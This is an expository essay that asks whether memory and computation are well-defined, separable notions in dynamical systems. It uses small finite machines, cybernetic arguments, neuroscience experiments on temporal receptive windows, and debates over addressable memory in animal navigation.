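# Is the distinction between memory and computation well-defined for a dynamical system?

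## What the question asks, and three small machines to test it on

A dynamical system changes over time according to a rule. Its current state and any outside input determine its next state, or at least the probabilities of the possible next states. Pendulums, digital circuits, brains and many neural networks are examples. The current state carries traces of what happened earlier and also helps determine what happens next. People usually call the first of these memory and the second computation, but it is not obvious whether the two can be separated in such a system.

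When someone presses "channel up" on a television, the tuner adds one to the current channel number and keeps the result for the next press. That number is both a record of all the earlier presses and the input to the next addition.

### State, update and readout

Write x(t) for the input at step t, s(t) for the state and y(t) for the output. Two rules then describe the system:

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

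y(t) = g(s(t))

The update rule f turns the present state and input into the next state, and the readout rule g turns the state into an output. The state is everything about the system now that, together with future inputs, determines what it does next or the odds of each possibility. If two different pasts lead to the same state, no one can tell from the system's later behavior which one occurred.

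A finite machine's states can be listed, and its update rule can be written as a table. Without its readout, the machine is a semiautomaton, which *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (Zimmermann, 2020) defines as a finite machine with inputs but no outputs. The number of states limits how many different pasts the machine can distinguish. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) points out that a network of N on/off units has at most 2^N states. Ten units can therefore separate at most 1,024 classes of history, however long the history is.

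In a continuous-time system, the update gives the state's rate of change: ds/dt = f(s(t), x(t)). The readout is still y(t) = g(s(t)). *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) uses this form for a recurrent policy, a controller that picks actions, for example for a walking robot, from an internal state that it updates with every observation.

A recurrent network is a neural network whose internal activity at one step feeds into the next. Its state is a list of numbers, often called the hidden state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) observe in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that once training has fixed the strengths of its connections, the network is a semiautomaton with infinitely many states. Conversely, *Semidirect Fourier Delta Attention* (2026) writes any finite machine as a small linear network. State number i becomes a column of zeros with a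 single 1 in place i, and each input has its own matrix, which multiplies the column to give the next state. So a definition of memory proposed for finite machines can be tested on networks, and vice versa.

A network can also keep traces of its past in f itself, because training changes the connections. Dehghani's chapter discusses the 1943 model of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, where the connections never change, but after an event ends, a loop of active units can still retain the fact that it happened. Dehghani calls the activity "fast dynamical memory" and the connections "slower structural memory".

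Mixing these up causes confusion. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid, with or without a visible path on the floor. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path, and they concluded that the agent had moved part of its memory into the environment. They count weights as memory. Their agents act on the current observation alone and carry no activity forward, so the result doesn't directly bear on memory in activity. From here on, "memory" means memory in activity unless the text mentions connections.

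### A latch, a parity machine and a delay line

The latch holds one bit. It accepts three inputs: write 0, write 1 and hold.

| State now | After "write 0" | After "write 1" | After "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the machine starts at 0 and receives the inputs write 1, hold, hold, write 0, its state goes 1, 1, 1, 0. The readout gives the bit. Engineers also call this machine a flip-flop, and it is used as a test for neural networks. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) describes the flip-flop task as one in which a model has to recall the most recent write, and every write destroys the value before it.

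The parity machine also holds one bit. Its state flips whenever the input is 1 and stays put when the input is 0.

| State now | After input 0 | After input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) writes the update as g(t) = g(t−1) + x(t) mod 2, which adds the input to the previous state and keeps the remainder after dividing by two. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 1, 0 produce the states 1, 0, 0. The state is 1 if the inputs so far contain an odd number of 1s and 0 if they contain an even number. Here too the readout outputs the bit.

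The delay line has three cells and holds the last three inputs, newest on the left. At each step every bit moves one cell to the right, the new input enters on the left, and the oldest bit drops out.

| State now | After input 0 | After input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 100 |
| 001 | 000 | 100 |
| 010 | 001 | 101 |
| 011 | 001 | 101 |
| 100 | 010 | 110 |
| 101 | 010 | 110 |
| 110 | 011 | 111 |
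| 111 | 011 | 111 |

Starting from 000, the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 produce the states 100, 110, 011, 101. The output is the rightmost cell, so the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1. From the third step on, each output repeats the input from two steps earlier.

Which of these machines store, and which compute? It is worth settling on an answer before reading on.

The natural guess is that the latch and the delay line store, while the parity machine computes. The usual names fit this guess. Liu and colleagues call a two-state machine like the latch a "memory unit" and the parity machine a counter. Programming also gives it some support. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares the latch to setting a variable to a given value (x = 4, and later x = 2) and counters like the parity machine to changing a variable by reference to itself (x = x + 5). The new value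 depends on the old one only in the second case. Current Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the tasks with plain overwriting but got worse on the self-referential ones as sequences grew longer. Recurrent models trained directly on the same tasks handled both kinds on much longer sequences, so the gap depends partly on the network doing the task.

The tables cast doubt on the guess. The column for "hold" in the latch and the column for input 0 in the parity machine are identical: 0 goes to 0 and 1 goes to 1. If holding a bit is storage in the latch, it is hard to see why it would be anything else in the parity machine. The latch, the basic storage element of digital electronics, can also be built from computing elements. A standard design takes two NOR gates, which output 1 only when both their inputs are 0, and feeds the output of each into the other.

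### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Some of the proposals for separating memory from computation rest on information theory, which needs three ideas here.

A bit is the amount of information one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A cell that holds a 0 or a 1 can carry at most one bit, and less if one value is more likely than the other.

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is, in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

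Mutual information measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and swapping X and Y doesn't change it.

If a fair coin chooses each input to the delay line, then after three steps its state shares 3 bits with the last three inputs and none with any earlier input. If the parity machine receives the same coin flips from a known starting state, its state shares exactly 1 bit with the whole input sequence. From the second step on, however, it shares zero bits with any single input, because one other unknown flip makes the total equally likely to be odd or even.

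Suppose the latch's three inputs are equally likely. After many steps, its state shares very nearly 1 bit with the whole input sequence, as in the parity machine. But it also shares two thirds of a bit with the latest input and about 0.05 bits with the one before. The two machines hold the same amount of information about their whole history, so that total alone can't justify saying that only the latch remembers. They differ in whether the information can be traced to particular inputs.

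### Three questions that sound like one

A dynamical system's state is distinct from its update rule. The parity machine's state is a 0 or a 1, its update rule is a table with four entries, and one can set the state to 1 without changing the table. Nobody in the debate denies this distinction, but it does little to settle whether memory differs from computation. The open question is how to describe the state, which is both a record of the past and an input to the next update.

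A more substantial question is whether one part of the state stores information while another part computes. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined this by training a small recurrent network to add two numbers digit by digit, with noise that forced its units to be either fully on or fully off. For binary numbers, three units stayed active. One held the carry, one held the carry from the step before, and one acted as an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one of two digits is 1. The XOR unit depends only on the current digits, so addition does not require remembering its value. It is part of the state because this network's readout takes only the state as input. This apparent separation between storing and computing mostly disappeared for decimal numbers, where ten units stayed active and only the one that held the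 carry had a clear meaning.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández then added a layer that received the input and the state together. The recurrent part shrank to two active units whatever the number base, and both were needed for the carry. This network has separate parts for memory and computation. The task had not changed, so the clean split came from how the engineers wired the network.

One can also ask how much of a behaviour is due to memory and how much to computation. The answer can differ between machines that produce the same behaviour. The parity machine stores one bit and does a little computation at each step. Liu and colleagues show that a single layer of a transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence at once and passes no state from step to step, can produce the same outputs by adding up all the inputs so far and taking the remainder after division by two. This requires every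 past input to remain available.

This is a problem for measurements that look only at behaviour. *Memory Lens* (2016) estimates, in bits, how much an agent uses past observations to choose its actions. It treats the agent as a black box, so it can compare agents that are built differently, and could in principle apply to animals. But two systems with identical behaviour will get the same estimate even if one keeps a running bit and the other rereads everything. The estimate measures how much the past affects what a system does, but not how the system divides the work between memory and computation.

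### Why "memory" became the default word

Researchers who interpret trained agents run into this problem because the field's terms tend to presuppose an answer. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) defines a "memory model" as a function that takes an old hidden state and a stretch of recent experience and returns a new hidden state. This is just an update, so by this definition the parity machine's table is as much a memory model as the latch's. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the label in its title and displays groups of hidden units as "memory chips".

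Martin and colleagues list several meanings of "memory" in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward: dependence on the past, the capacity of the internal state, experience stored for training, and even the use of a recurrent network. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* that these varied meanings, and the lack of a shared way to test for memory, lead to wrong judgments about what agents can remember. The meaning of "computation" is also unsettled. *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* (2022) favours applying the word liberally to physical processes, though it grants that it sounds odd to say the planets compute their orbits. It also remarks that no analog computer computes anything by the standards of Marco Giunti, an author it recommends.

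The choice of word affects what people look for. Someone who thinks of hidden activity as memory will search it for records of past inputs and may overlook a half-finished plan. Such plans seem to exist even in agents that play games where the whole board is visible and nothing past needs remembering. It is just as easy to mistake memory for planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), simple decoders (fitted formulas that estimate some quantity from a network's activity) recovered a foraging agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and into the future. The paper counts the past positions as memory and the future ones as planning. But an agent's recent positions limit where it can soon be, so a good record of recent movement would let a decoder recover some future positions even if the agent did no planning.

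### Four tests for "well-defined"

Here, a distinction is well-defined if applying it to a given system always produces the same answer and someone can check that answer. Four tests make this definition more precise.

The verdict should stay the same when a machine is described in an equivalent way. The mildest such change is renaming, and Zimmermann calls two semiautomata isomorphic when relabelling states and inputs turns one into the other. If the parity machine's states are called +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the update for input 1 becomes multiplication by −1. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* builds a one-number recurrent model this way. A definition that counts one version as addition and the other as only a stored sign depends on the notation. Looser kinds of equivalence include covering, where one machine can do another's job, possibly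 with a different internal structure. A verdict that survives renaming may still change under covering.

Competent people measuring the same system should reach the same verdict. The hidden state of a recurrent policy shows how this can fail. On the standard reading, it tracks a belief, meaning the probabilities of the situations the world might be in given everything observed so far, which sounds like memory. Leeftink and colleagues argue that it can instead track the gradient of the value function, which measures how the best achievable cost would change if the situation shifted slightly. That sounds like the result of a computation about what to do. In the linear case with Gaussian noise, which they work out exactly, the hidden state of an optimal controller of their type is h = Px̂, where x̂ is the best running estimate of the world's situation and P is a fixed invertible matrix. One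 analyst can multiply h by the inverse of P and find an estimate built from past observations, while another can read h directly as a value gradient, and neither is wrong. The result is less clear in trained networks. On a nonlinear task, Leeftink and colleagues found that when reward was the only training signal, most hidden states held no gradient information beyond what one could read linearly from the environment's state.

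How much a system stores and how much it computes should be able to vary separately, or there would be little reason to keep two words. *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures* (2018) offers some evidence that they can. It describes decoders trained to recover earlier characters from the state of text-predicting networks whose weights stayed fixed. How well a network's state preserved a character correlated poorly with how well the network predicted it. This is only suggestive, because a decoder can detect information that the network doesn't use, and prediction accuracy is at best a rough proxy for computation.

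Finally, an experiment should be able to prove the verdict wrong. With real agents, one can compare runs that carry the recurrent state over from the previous step with runs that reset it, as *HRM-Agent* (2025) does to look for reuse of earlier work. The three small machines allow a cleaner test, in which one flips a single bit of the state and compares the machine with an undisturbed copy that receives the same inputs. The error disappears from the delay line after at most three inputs, lasts in the latch until the next write, and never disappears from the parity machine, whatever inputs follow. Anyone who classifies the parity machine's bit as computation and the other two machines' state as memory has to explain why a disturbance lasts longest in the machine whose state they don't count as memory.

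## The view that storing and processing cannot be separated

One response to this difficulty is to deny that memory and computation are separate things. Cyberneticians argued in the 1950s and 1960s that "memory" reflects how much of a machine an observer can see, and that nobody will find it by opening the machine up. Some neuroscientists have since reached a similar view from brain recordings. They hold that the same circuits keep traces of the past and process new input, so it is a mistake to look for a separate store.

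### Ashby's two observers

The cybernetic argument comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. He wanted to know what happens when someone studies a machine but can see only some of its variables. He thought psychologists were largely in this position, because they cannot see the events in a subject's brain during a session.

His example is a box with two parts, A and Z. Both receive the same input, and A is also affected by the state of Z. The question is when A will show a certain behaviour, B. It does so only when the input has the value α and Z is in the state y. Z is in state y exactly when the input had the value µ one step earlier. Here is a short run of the box, assuming that the input just before step 1 was not µ:

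| Step | Input | State of Z | Does A show B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | not y | no |
| 2 | µ | not y | no |
| 3 | α | y | yes |
| 4 | α | not y | no |

An observer called One can see the whole table and reports, without needing to mention the past, that B appears whenever the input is α and Z is at y. A second observer, Two, cannot see the column for Z. Two sees the same input at steps 1, 3 and 4, but B appears only at step 3, so Two cannot predict B from the present input alone. Two then looks further back and finds that B appears whenever α comes straight after µ.

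Both rules work, because anyone who knows Z's present state also knows whether the last input was µ, and vice versa. Observer One can say that the box has no memory, since its present state fully accounts for what it does. Observer Two can answer that it must have a memory, since what it does depends on the past.

Ashby draws a general rule from this. When an observer can no longer predict a deterministic system because part of it is hidden, the observer may be able to predict it again by taking its history into account. In doing so, the observer attributes some form of memory to the system. The hidden trace may have been left at any time in the past, provided it still remains.

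He repeats the argument with a calculator that has a magnetic tape. Ten minutes ago an operator either closed a switch, which magnetised a spot on the tape +, or left it open, which magnetised the spot −. The calculator will now produce a 1 if the spot is + and a 2 if it is −. Someone who can see the tape predicts the result from it, but someone who can't has to ask what the operator did ten minutes ago, and will insist that the machine has memory.

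The same thing happens with animals. A friend's dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past, and the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Ashby thinks memory is "a relation between a system and an observer", and that it changes with what the observer can see. On his view, an observer who explains behaviour by memory is admitting that they cannot see part of the system. He thinks the confusion begins when we say that the dog "has" a memory, much as it might have a patch of black hair, and then start looking for the thing.

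### Fixing the boundary of the system

The argument is sound as far as it goes, because it follows from the definition of a state. An observer who sees the full state, as One does, never needs the past. But One's view also implies that nothing has a memory, including the calculator with its tape. This is a serious drawback, because engineers need some word for what the tape does.

The quarrel also ends once the observers say which system they mean. As Ashby himself points out, One means the system made up of the input, A and Z, while Two means only the input and A. Without Z, One would also need the past to make predictions, and Two would stop needing it if someone uncovered Z. Whether a prediction requires the past therefore depends on the choice of variables, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because everyone who chooses the same variables gets the same answer. A car's speed likewise depends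 on what it is measured against.

Z's state carries information about the previous input that the present input does not supply. This is memory of inputs in the sense used here, and the box has it whether One or Two is observing. The observers differ only in whether they have to mention the past to predict B.

This box is also odd evidence that storing and processing cannot be separated, because it seems to have a part for each. As far as B is concerned, Z only keeps a trace of the last input for one step, and A combines that trace with the present input. The division is even clearer between the tape and the calculator. Ashby was arguing against the idea that memory is an objective thing inside a system. One can accept much of his argument and still hold that some systems keep their traces in one place and use them in another.

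This argument applies equally to all three small machines. An observer who sees the whole state never needs the past, but one who sees only the inputs has to look back two steps for the delay line, to the last write for the latch, and all the way to a known starting state for the parity machine. This gives no reason to say that the latch remembers while the parity machine computes. If needing the past is the mark of memory, the parity machine is the clearest example of the three.

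### Von Foerster on records and remembering

Heinz von Foerster, in *What Is Memory that It May Have Hindsight and Foresight as well?* (1969), complained instead that people confuse remembering with storage. Storage gives back what went in. A woman who leaves her mink coat with a furrier for the summer expects to get the same coat back in the autumn, not a slip of paper with the words "here is your mink coat". But when someone asks von Foerster what he ate on a flight, he answers with a sentence about filet mignon and French fries, not with the food itself. He isn't replaying a sentence that someone once read to him either, because nobody had told him what the courses were. He had turned an experience into words, which a store does not do.

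He made the same point about computers in *Thoughts and Notes on Cognition*, arguing that what engineers call a computer's memory is a store and that its contents are a record. To illustrate, he imagines how a music-shop clerk would react to a customer who asked for the "memory" of Beethoven's Fifth instead of a record.

Von Foerster then makes the much stronger claim that although we can distinguish perceiving, remembering and inferring in thought, anyone who tries to isolate them "functionally or locally" is bound to fail. He argues that a system without memory would only pass things through, and that memory would be reduced to recording if the system could not infer. He cites the physiologist Jerzy Konorski, who studied conditioned reflexes in dogs and concluded that receiving information and using it are a single process.

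To show how a machine could depend on its past without storing it, he describes one whose output Y is computed from the present input X and its own previous output Y′, which comes back through a delay:

Y = F(X, Y′)

The same rule produced the previous output, so one can replace Y′ with F(X′, Y″), where X′ is the previous input and Y″ is the output before that. Repeating this substitution back to the start shows that the output depends on every earlier input and on the machine's starting state. Yet von Foerster says the machine stores no representations of past events, except for those travelling through the delay loop.

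The exception matters because the contents of the loop are the machine's state. The parity machine has this form, with F as addition modulo two, and it supports his case because the one bit its loop carries is not a record of any particular input. But the latch has the same form. Its F returns the new value after a write and Y′ after a hold, so its loop carries an exact record of the last write. Whether a recursive machine keeps records therefore depends on F and can't be determined from the general formula.

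Von Foerster also considers a network of four neurons that comes close to having a separate memory. One neuron, A, can always trigger a response, and another, B, is too weak to do so alone. If A and B ever fire together, they start a third neuron, which then keeps itself firing through a loop and gives B the extra help it needs. From then on, B alone triggers the response. He accepts that the loop records the event but denies that it is an isolated memory. He argues that the loop's activity implies only that A and B once fired together, and that the network's ability to treat B like A lies in its wiring as a whole. He is right that the loop's meaning depends on the network, since an active loop would signify something else in another one. But the record can still be located, because silencing the loop makes the network ignore B again when B fires alone.

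His test for storage is whether what was put in comes back out. The delay line and the latch pass and the parity machine fails, which matches the natural guess about these machines and gives a reason for it. But the result depends on the readout. Suppose an engineer gives the delay line a new readout that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three cells contain a 1. The inputs no longer come back, so the delay line is no longer a store by this test, even though its cells hold exactly what they held before.

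### Process memory in the brain

*Hierarchical process memory* (Hasson, Chen and Honey, 2015) objects to traditional models of working memory, which keeps information available for a few seconds while a person uses it. These models have buffers for sounds and images and a controller that manages them, a layout borrowed from computers, where the processor is separate from the memory chips. The usual experiments suit this layout because people have to hold something in mind through a delay in which nothing new needs processing. In ordinary listening, people have to remember earlier words while processing new ones. When they hear a sentence about a boy who took a ball and kicked it into the goal, they need the earlier words to understand "it", and more words are already arriving.

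They propose the term "process memory" for traces of the past that a circuit is actively using to process new input. They argue that virtually every circuit in the cortex has some process memory, and that circuits differ in how far back it reaches. This reach, which they call the temporal receptive window, is the length of time over which earlier parts of a film or story can affect how a brain area processes the present moment.

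Several experiments have measured these windows by scrambling films and stories. The first, in *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), used silent films and fMRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context* (2025), Hasson recalls that his group cut the films into single frames, clips of a few seconds and plot fragments of 30 to 40 seconds. Early visual areas responded reliably no matter how the researchers rearranged the pieces, but several higher areas did not.

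Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011), in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, did the same with a spoken story. They played it whole, backwards, and with its words, sentences or paragraphs shuffled. Shuffling changed the order of these units but left each one intact. For each place in the brain, they then correlated the activity of different people who had heard the same version. A high correlation means that the sound was driving activity there consistently.

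Early auditory cortex responded reliably to all five versions of the story, including the backward one. Areas further along the temporal lobe needed longer and longer intact stretches to do so. The temporoparietal junction, the angular gyrus and the medial prefrontal cortex responded reliably only to the whole story and to shuffled paragraphs. Hasson and colleagues put the shortest windows at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, enough to combine a few speech sounds into a word. Medium windows last several seconds, about the length of a sentence, and the longest last tens to hundreds of seconds.

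The windows seem to cover a certain amount of speech more than a certain number of seconds. When researchers sped up or slowed down the speech, brain responses shortened or lengthened to match, though at double speed both the matching and the listeners' understanding began to fail. This scaling is hard to explain if traces simply fade at a constant rate, and it favours the idea that what a brain area keeps depends on what it is processing.

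Hasson and colleagues also cite a finding that fits their hierarchy but is less helpful to the claim that storing and processing are inseparable. Researchers measured how long random fluctuations in firing lasted in seven areas of the macaque cortex while the animals were resting, and found that they were shorter in sensory areas and longer in prefrontal ones. The researchers could measure this kind of persistence when the circuit had no stimulus to process.

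### What the scrambling experiments measure

Scrambling tests memory only indirectly. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* describes the standard procedure, in which researchers correlate people's responses within each version of a film, never across versions. If two parity machines start in the same state and receive the same shuffled inputs, their outputs will match perfectly, however thorough the shuffling. By this method the parity machine would have the shortest possible window, although its output depends on every input it has received.

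A brain area that averaged the last minute of sound would respond the same way in everyone who heard the same scrambled story. So when the higher areas stop responding reliably to scrambled stories, long memory can't be the whole explanation. These areas probably also need the material to make sense. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* reports that the areas that react to the order of paragraphs lie outside the core language areas and resemble networks that support social thinking, among others. So areas with a longer window may do a different job as well as having a longer memory. If so, the measurement mixes retention with processing and can't show whether the two could be separated.

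Chien and Honey (2020) avoided this problem in *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex*. One group heard the segments of a story in their original order, A, B, C, D, while another heard them in an order such as A, C, B, D. Both groups therefore sometimes heard the same sentence after different contexts, and the researchers could measure how long the difference in context affected brain activity. This is similar to the earlier test of flipping one bit in a machine and comparing it with an undisturbed copy, in which only the parity machine never recovered.

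Chien and Honey found that the brain responses did align, fastest in sensory areas and next in mid-level areas, while some higher areas took more than ten seconds. This confirms the hierarchy without relying on whether a scrambled story makes sense.

The design also works in reverse. When both groups have just heard segment A and one goes on to B while the other goes on to C, their shared context should gradually stop mattering, and one can time how fast it does. *Narrative event segmentation in the cortical reservoir* uses these results to ask whether long windows come from slow neurons or from some processing that imposes the slowness. The simplest model of slow neurons is a running average:

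s(t) = ρ·s(t−1) + (1−ρ)·x(t)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If two copies of this system start in different states and receive the same inputs, the gap between them is multiplied by ρ at every step. With ρ = 0.9, it halves about every six and a half steps. The influence of any old input shrinks at the same rate, so an area that is slow to build up a new context must be equally slow to forget an old one.

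Chien and Honey found that the cortex can drop earlier context when the situation calls for it, and their modelling suggests that surprise triggers the updating or resetting. An area like this behaves more like the latch than a running average, because the input determines whether the old content stays. That supports process memory in one respect, since what a circuit keeps depends on how it handles new input. But in a model with a context and a gate, what the circuit holds is still distinct from the operation that determines whether it is kept.

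Hasson reports that other laboratories have since found the hierarchy of timescales in people, monkeys and rodents, using several recording methods. The hierarchy itself is well supported. He also sees support for process memory in artificial neural networks, where each unit both processes signals and can change its connections, and where recurrent activity or attention replaces a separate short-term store. This comparison offers weaker support than it first appears to, because changes in connections are not memory in activity, and attention, the mechanism by which a transformer consults earlier parts of its input, looks rather like keeping a record and reading it.

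### Same place, different functions

Hasson and colleagues conclude that the traditional split between memory and ongoing processing is artificial. Much of their evidence concerns where the two occur. The circuits that researchers identify as a buffer for speech sounds often appear to be the ones that process speech. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, learning changes the connections of the same sensory and motor neurons that produce the behaviour, and the animal has no separate memory system. This is good evidence against a dedicated memory area for every task, but it leaves open whether storing and processing are distinct functions that share tissue.

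The latch shows the difference between these claims. In the standard design with two NOR gates, both gates take part in writing and holding, so neither is "the memory". Yet an engineer can disable either function alone. If the engineer cuts the feedback wires and fixes the inputs they fed at 0, the circuit still gives the right output during a write, but during a hold its output goes to 1 regardless of what was written before. If the engineer disconnects the write lines instead, the circuit keeps its bit but accepts no new one.

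Hasson and colleagues themselves report that newer theories of working memory make this kind of distinction. In these theories, the visual areas that process new images also hold remembered ones, but signals from frontal and parietal areas protect the remembered images from interference. Process memory similarly adds two control systems to the basic circuits, one for attention and one in and around the hippocampus for binding and consolidating memories. People with hippocampal damage lose much of their ability to retain episodes from their lives, but can still follow a conversation or summarise a short passage. So at least some long-term storage can fail while moment-to-moment processing continues.

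Kerdels and Peters, in *Challenging the Intuition about Memory and Computation in Theories of Cognition* (2019), argue that brains could not use containers even if containers had evolved, because neurons keep adjusting how they respond, and the rest of the network would gradually become unable to read a stored pattern. They suggest that memory instead re-creates the network's earlier state of activity, through neurons that send feedback to the cells that drive them. When the feedback is off, signals pass upwards and the receiving neuron learns their patterns. When it is on, the neuron can hold its inputs in a pattern after the stimulus has gone, and strong enough feedback overrides the present input, as in recall. They offer no experiment to support this proposal. The circuit they describe does different jobs at different times, depending on the strength of a connection, so its functions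 again share a location but can still be distinguished.

A defender of process memory could reply that understanding a story is more like computing parity than like holding a bit in a latch. A circuit that lost what it had built up from the sentence so far could no longer do anything worth calling comprehension, just as a parity machine that loses its bit at every step can only repeat its latest input. That seems right, but the storage can survive without the processing. If the parity machine is damaged so that an input of 1 no longer flips the bit, it stops counting but still holds its bit indefinitely.

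## The view that some machines have separate storing and processing parts

Some machines seem to have separate parts for storing and processing. A laptop keeps its files on a drive, and its owner can move the drive to another laptop and open the same files there. Some cognitive scientists argue that brains must contain something like the drive. Mathematicians have proved that every finite machine is equivalent to a chain of very simple parts. Many people describe some of those parts as storing and the others as computing.

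### Gallistel and King's case for an addressable memory

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King made the argument about brains in *Memory and the computational brain* (2009). Their chapter on architectures starts with look-up tables, which pair each input with an output and have no memory. It adds "state memory" to get finite-state machines, and then "register memory", which Gallistel and King think animals need.

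Trettenbrein (2016) explains in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* that a finite-state machine stores information about the past only by changing the state of its processor. The latch, the parity machine and the delay line all work this way. A machine with registers can also write a symbol, leave it in place while processing other things, then find it and read it. In *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?*, Nagle, Stevensen and Ball disagree with Gallistel and King but define their proposal clearly. By their definition, a memory is read-write if storage is decoupled from processing and the machine reads back exactly what it wrote. It is addressable if each item is stored separately under an address.

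The main example is a desert ant. Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, describes an ant that wanders about in the Tunisian desert until it finds a dead scorpion, then heads straight home with a piece of it. Experimenters caught ants at the start of the homeward trip and released them on unfamiliar ground. The ants walked in the direction and for the distance that would have taken them home from the food. They went a metre or two past the place where the nest should have been, and then began to search. They had no familiar landmarks, so they must have worked out their position by adding up their own movements, which navigators call dead reckoning:

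position(t) = position(t−1) + step(t)

Gallistel adds in *The physical basis of memory* (2021) that some of these trips last more than an hour and cover more than 1,200 metres, so whatever holds the running total must not gradually lose it. He says that when the ant finds food, it copies the total into another memory location for later trips and reverses the total to find its way home.

Gallistel's main argument is that facts must be stored in a form that any later computation can use, because nobody can foresee which computations will need them. Suppose someone's spouse asks whether they can stop at the cleaners on the way to pick up the children. The answer depends on remembered driving times, the usual wait for a parking space and the preschool's penalty for lateness, none of which the person memorised for this purpose.

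Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, gives a related argument from the theory of computation. A finite-state machine can find the remainder when a number of any length is divided by 7, because seven states are enough. But it can't check whether brackets match in texts of unlimited length, because there is no limit to how many open brackets it might have to count. The machine's description limits its memory, regardless of the input. A more powerful system must be able to recruit more memory while it runs.

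Gallistel also argues against connections as a store. The strength of a connection depends on many things at once, such as how loud a sound was, how tasty the food was and how much time passed between them, and nobody can recover any of these from that one number. He therefore requires that one can work out from a memory's state the aspect of experience it stands for.

This requirement is too weak to distinguish a record from the result of a computation. Nobody can recover a single step of the ant's path from its running total either, because countless paths give the same total. Gallistel can fairly reply that the total stands for net displacement, which can be recovered from it. But the parity machine's bit then meets the requirement too, since it stands for whether the number of 1s was odd.

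### Do brains need registers?

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that dead reckoning needs a read/write memory, but doubts that it has to be digital. He objects to the claim that neural networks cannot contain such a memory. Gallistel and King concede that circulating activity or connection strengths could provide it. Piccinini points out that a digital computer, which has addressable memory, is a special kind of neural network. This is a good reply to the view that neural networks cannot have registers, but it doesn't show whether brains have them.

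Gallistel and King suggest that the store may be molecular, perhaps RNA inside neurons. Piccinini objects that they offer no evidence for this and ignore the failure of similar theories decades ago. Some evidence now counts against a store made only of connections between neurons. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* reports that researchers have brought back fear memories in rodents after chemically undoing the strengthening of the connections involved. The same review finds that the molecular alternative still lacks substantial evidence for a mechanism.

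Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, answers the ant argument with a working model by Bernardet, Bermúdez i Badia and Verschure. It has 36 columns of 100 cells, one column for each compass direction. While the ant walks in a given direction, signals arrive at the matching column. Each signal has a 5 per cent chance of switching on any given cell, which then stays on. The number of active cells in a column shows roughly how far the ant has gone that way, and later stages combine the columns to find the overall direction. On the recorded paths of real ants, the model pointed back to the start to within about 20 degrees, similar to the ants' own error. It uses 5,151 neurons, while the model that Gallistel and King criticised needs over two billion connections in just one of its seven arrays.

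The part of the model labelled "Memory" also does the adding. Each cell is a latch that receives only "write 1" or "hold", and the running total is the number of latches that are on, so adding and storing are the same event. The sum is imperfect because signals often land on cells that are already active. After 20 signals, about 64 cells should be active, whereas exact addition would give 100. Even so, the model does the task that was supposed to require a memory separate from processing.

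Nagle and colleagues use a similar model of scrub jays, which hide food and find it again, to argue that memory can be part of the computation. Their network links the features of a tray to the value of the food in it, and chooses suitable trays without a separate address for each. At the time, they were still extending the model to a harder case, in which a jay learns that a food goes bad only after burying it. Gallistel and King's argument is strongest in this case, because the new fact has to change how the bird uses an old record that it made for another purpose.

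Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe a kind of memory that is addressable without having registers. Each item has a key, for finding it, and a value, which is the content. Both are lists of numbers. In the simplest version, the memory is a table of numbers M, and storing an item adds the product of its key and value:

M ← M + kᵀv

To read from the table M, we multiply a query q by it to get qM. Suppose the key (1, 0) goes with the value (3, 5), and the key (0, 1) with (2, 7). The query (1, 0) then returns exactly (3, 5). But if the second key were (0.6, 0.8), the same query would return (4.2, 9.2), which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second. Items come back unaltered only if their keys don't overlap, so addressability in Gallistel and King's sense can be a matter of degree.

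Gershman and colleagues suggest that the brain stores keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex. This would be a real division between parts, but both parts belong to memory, since one is for finding memories and the other is for storing their content. The division leaves open where processing happens.

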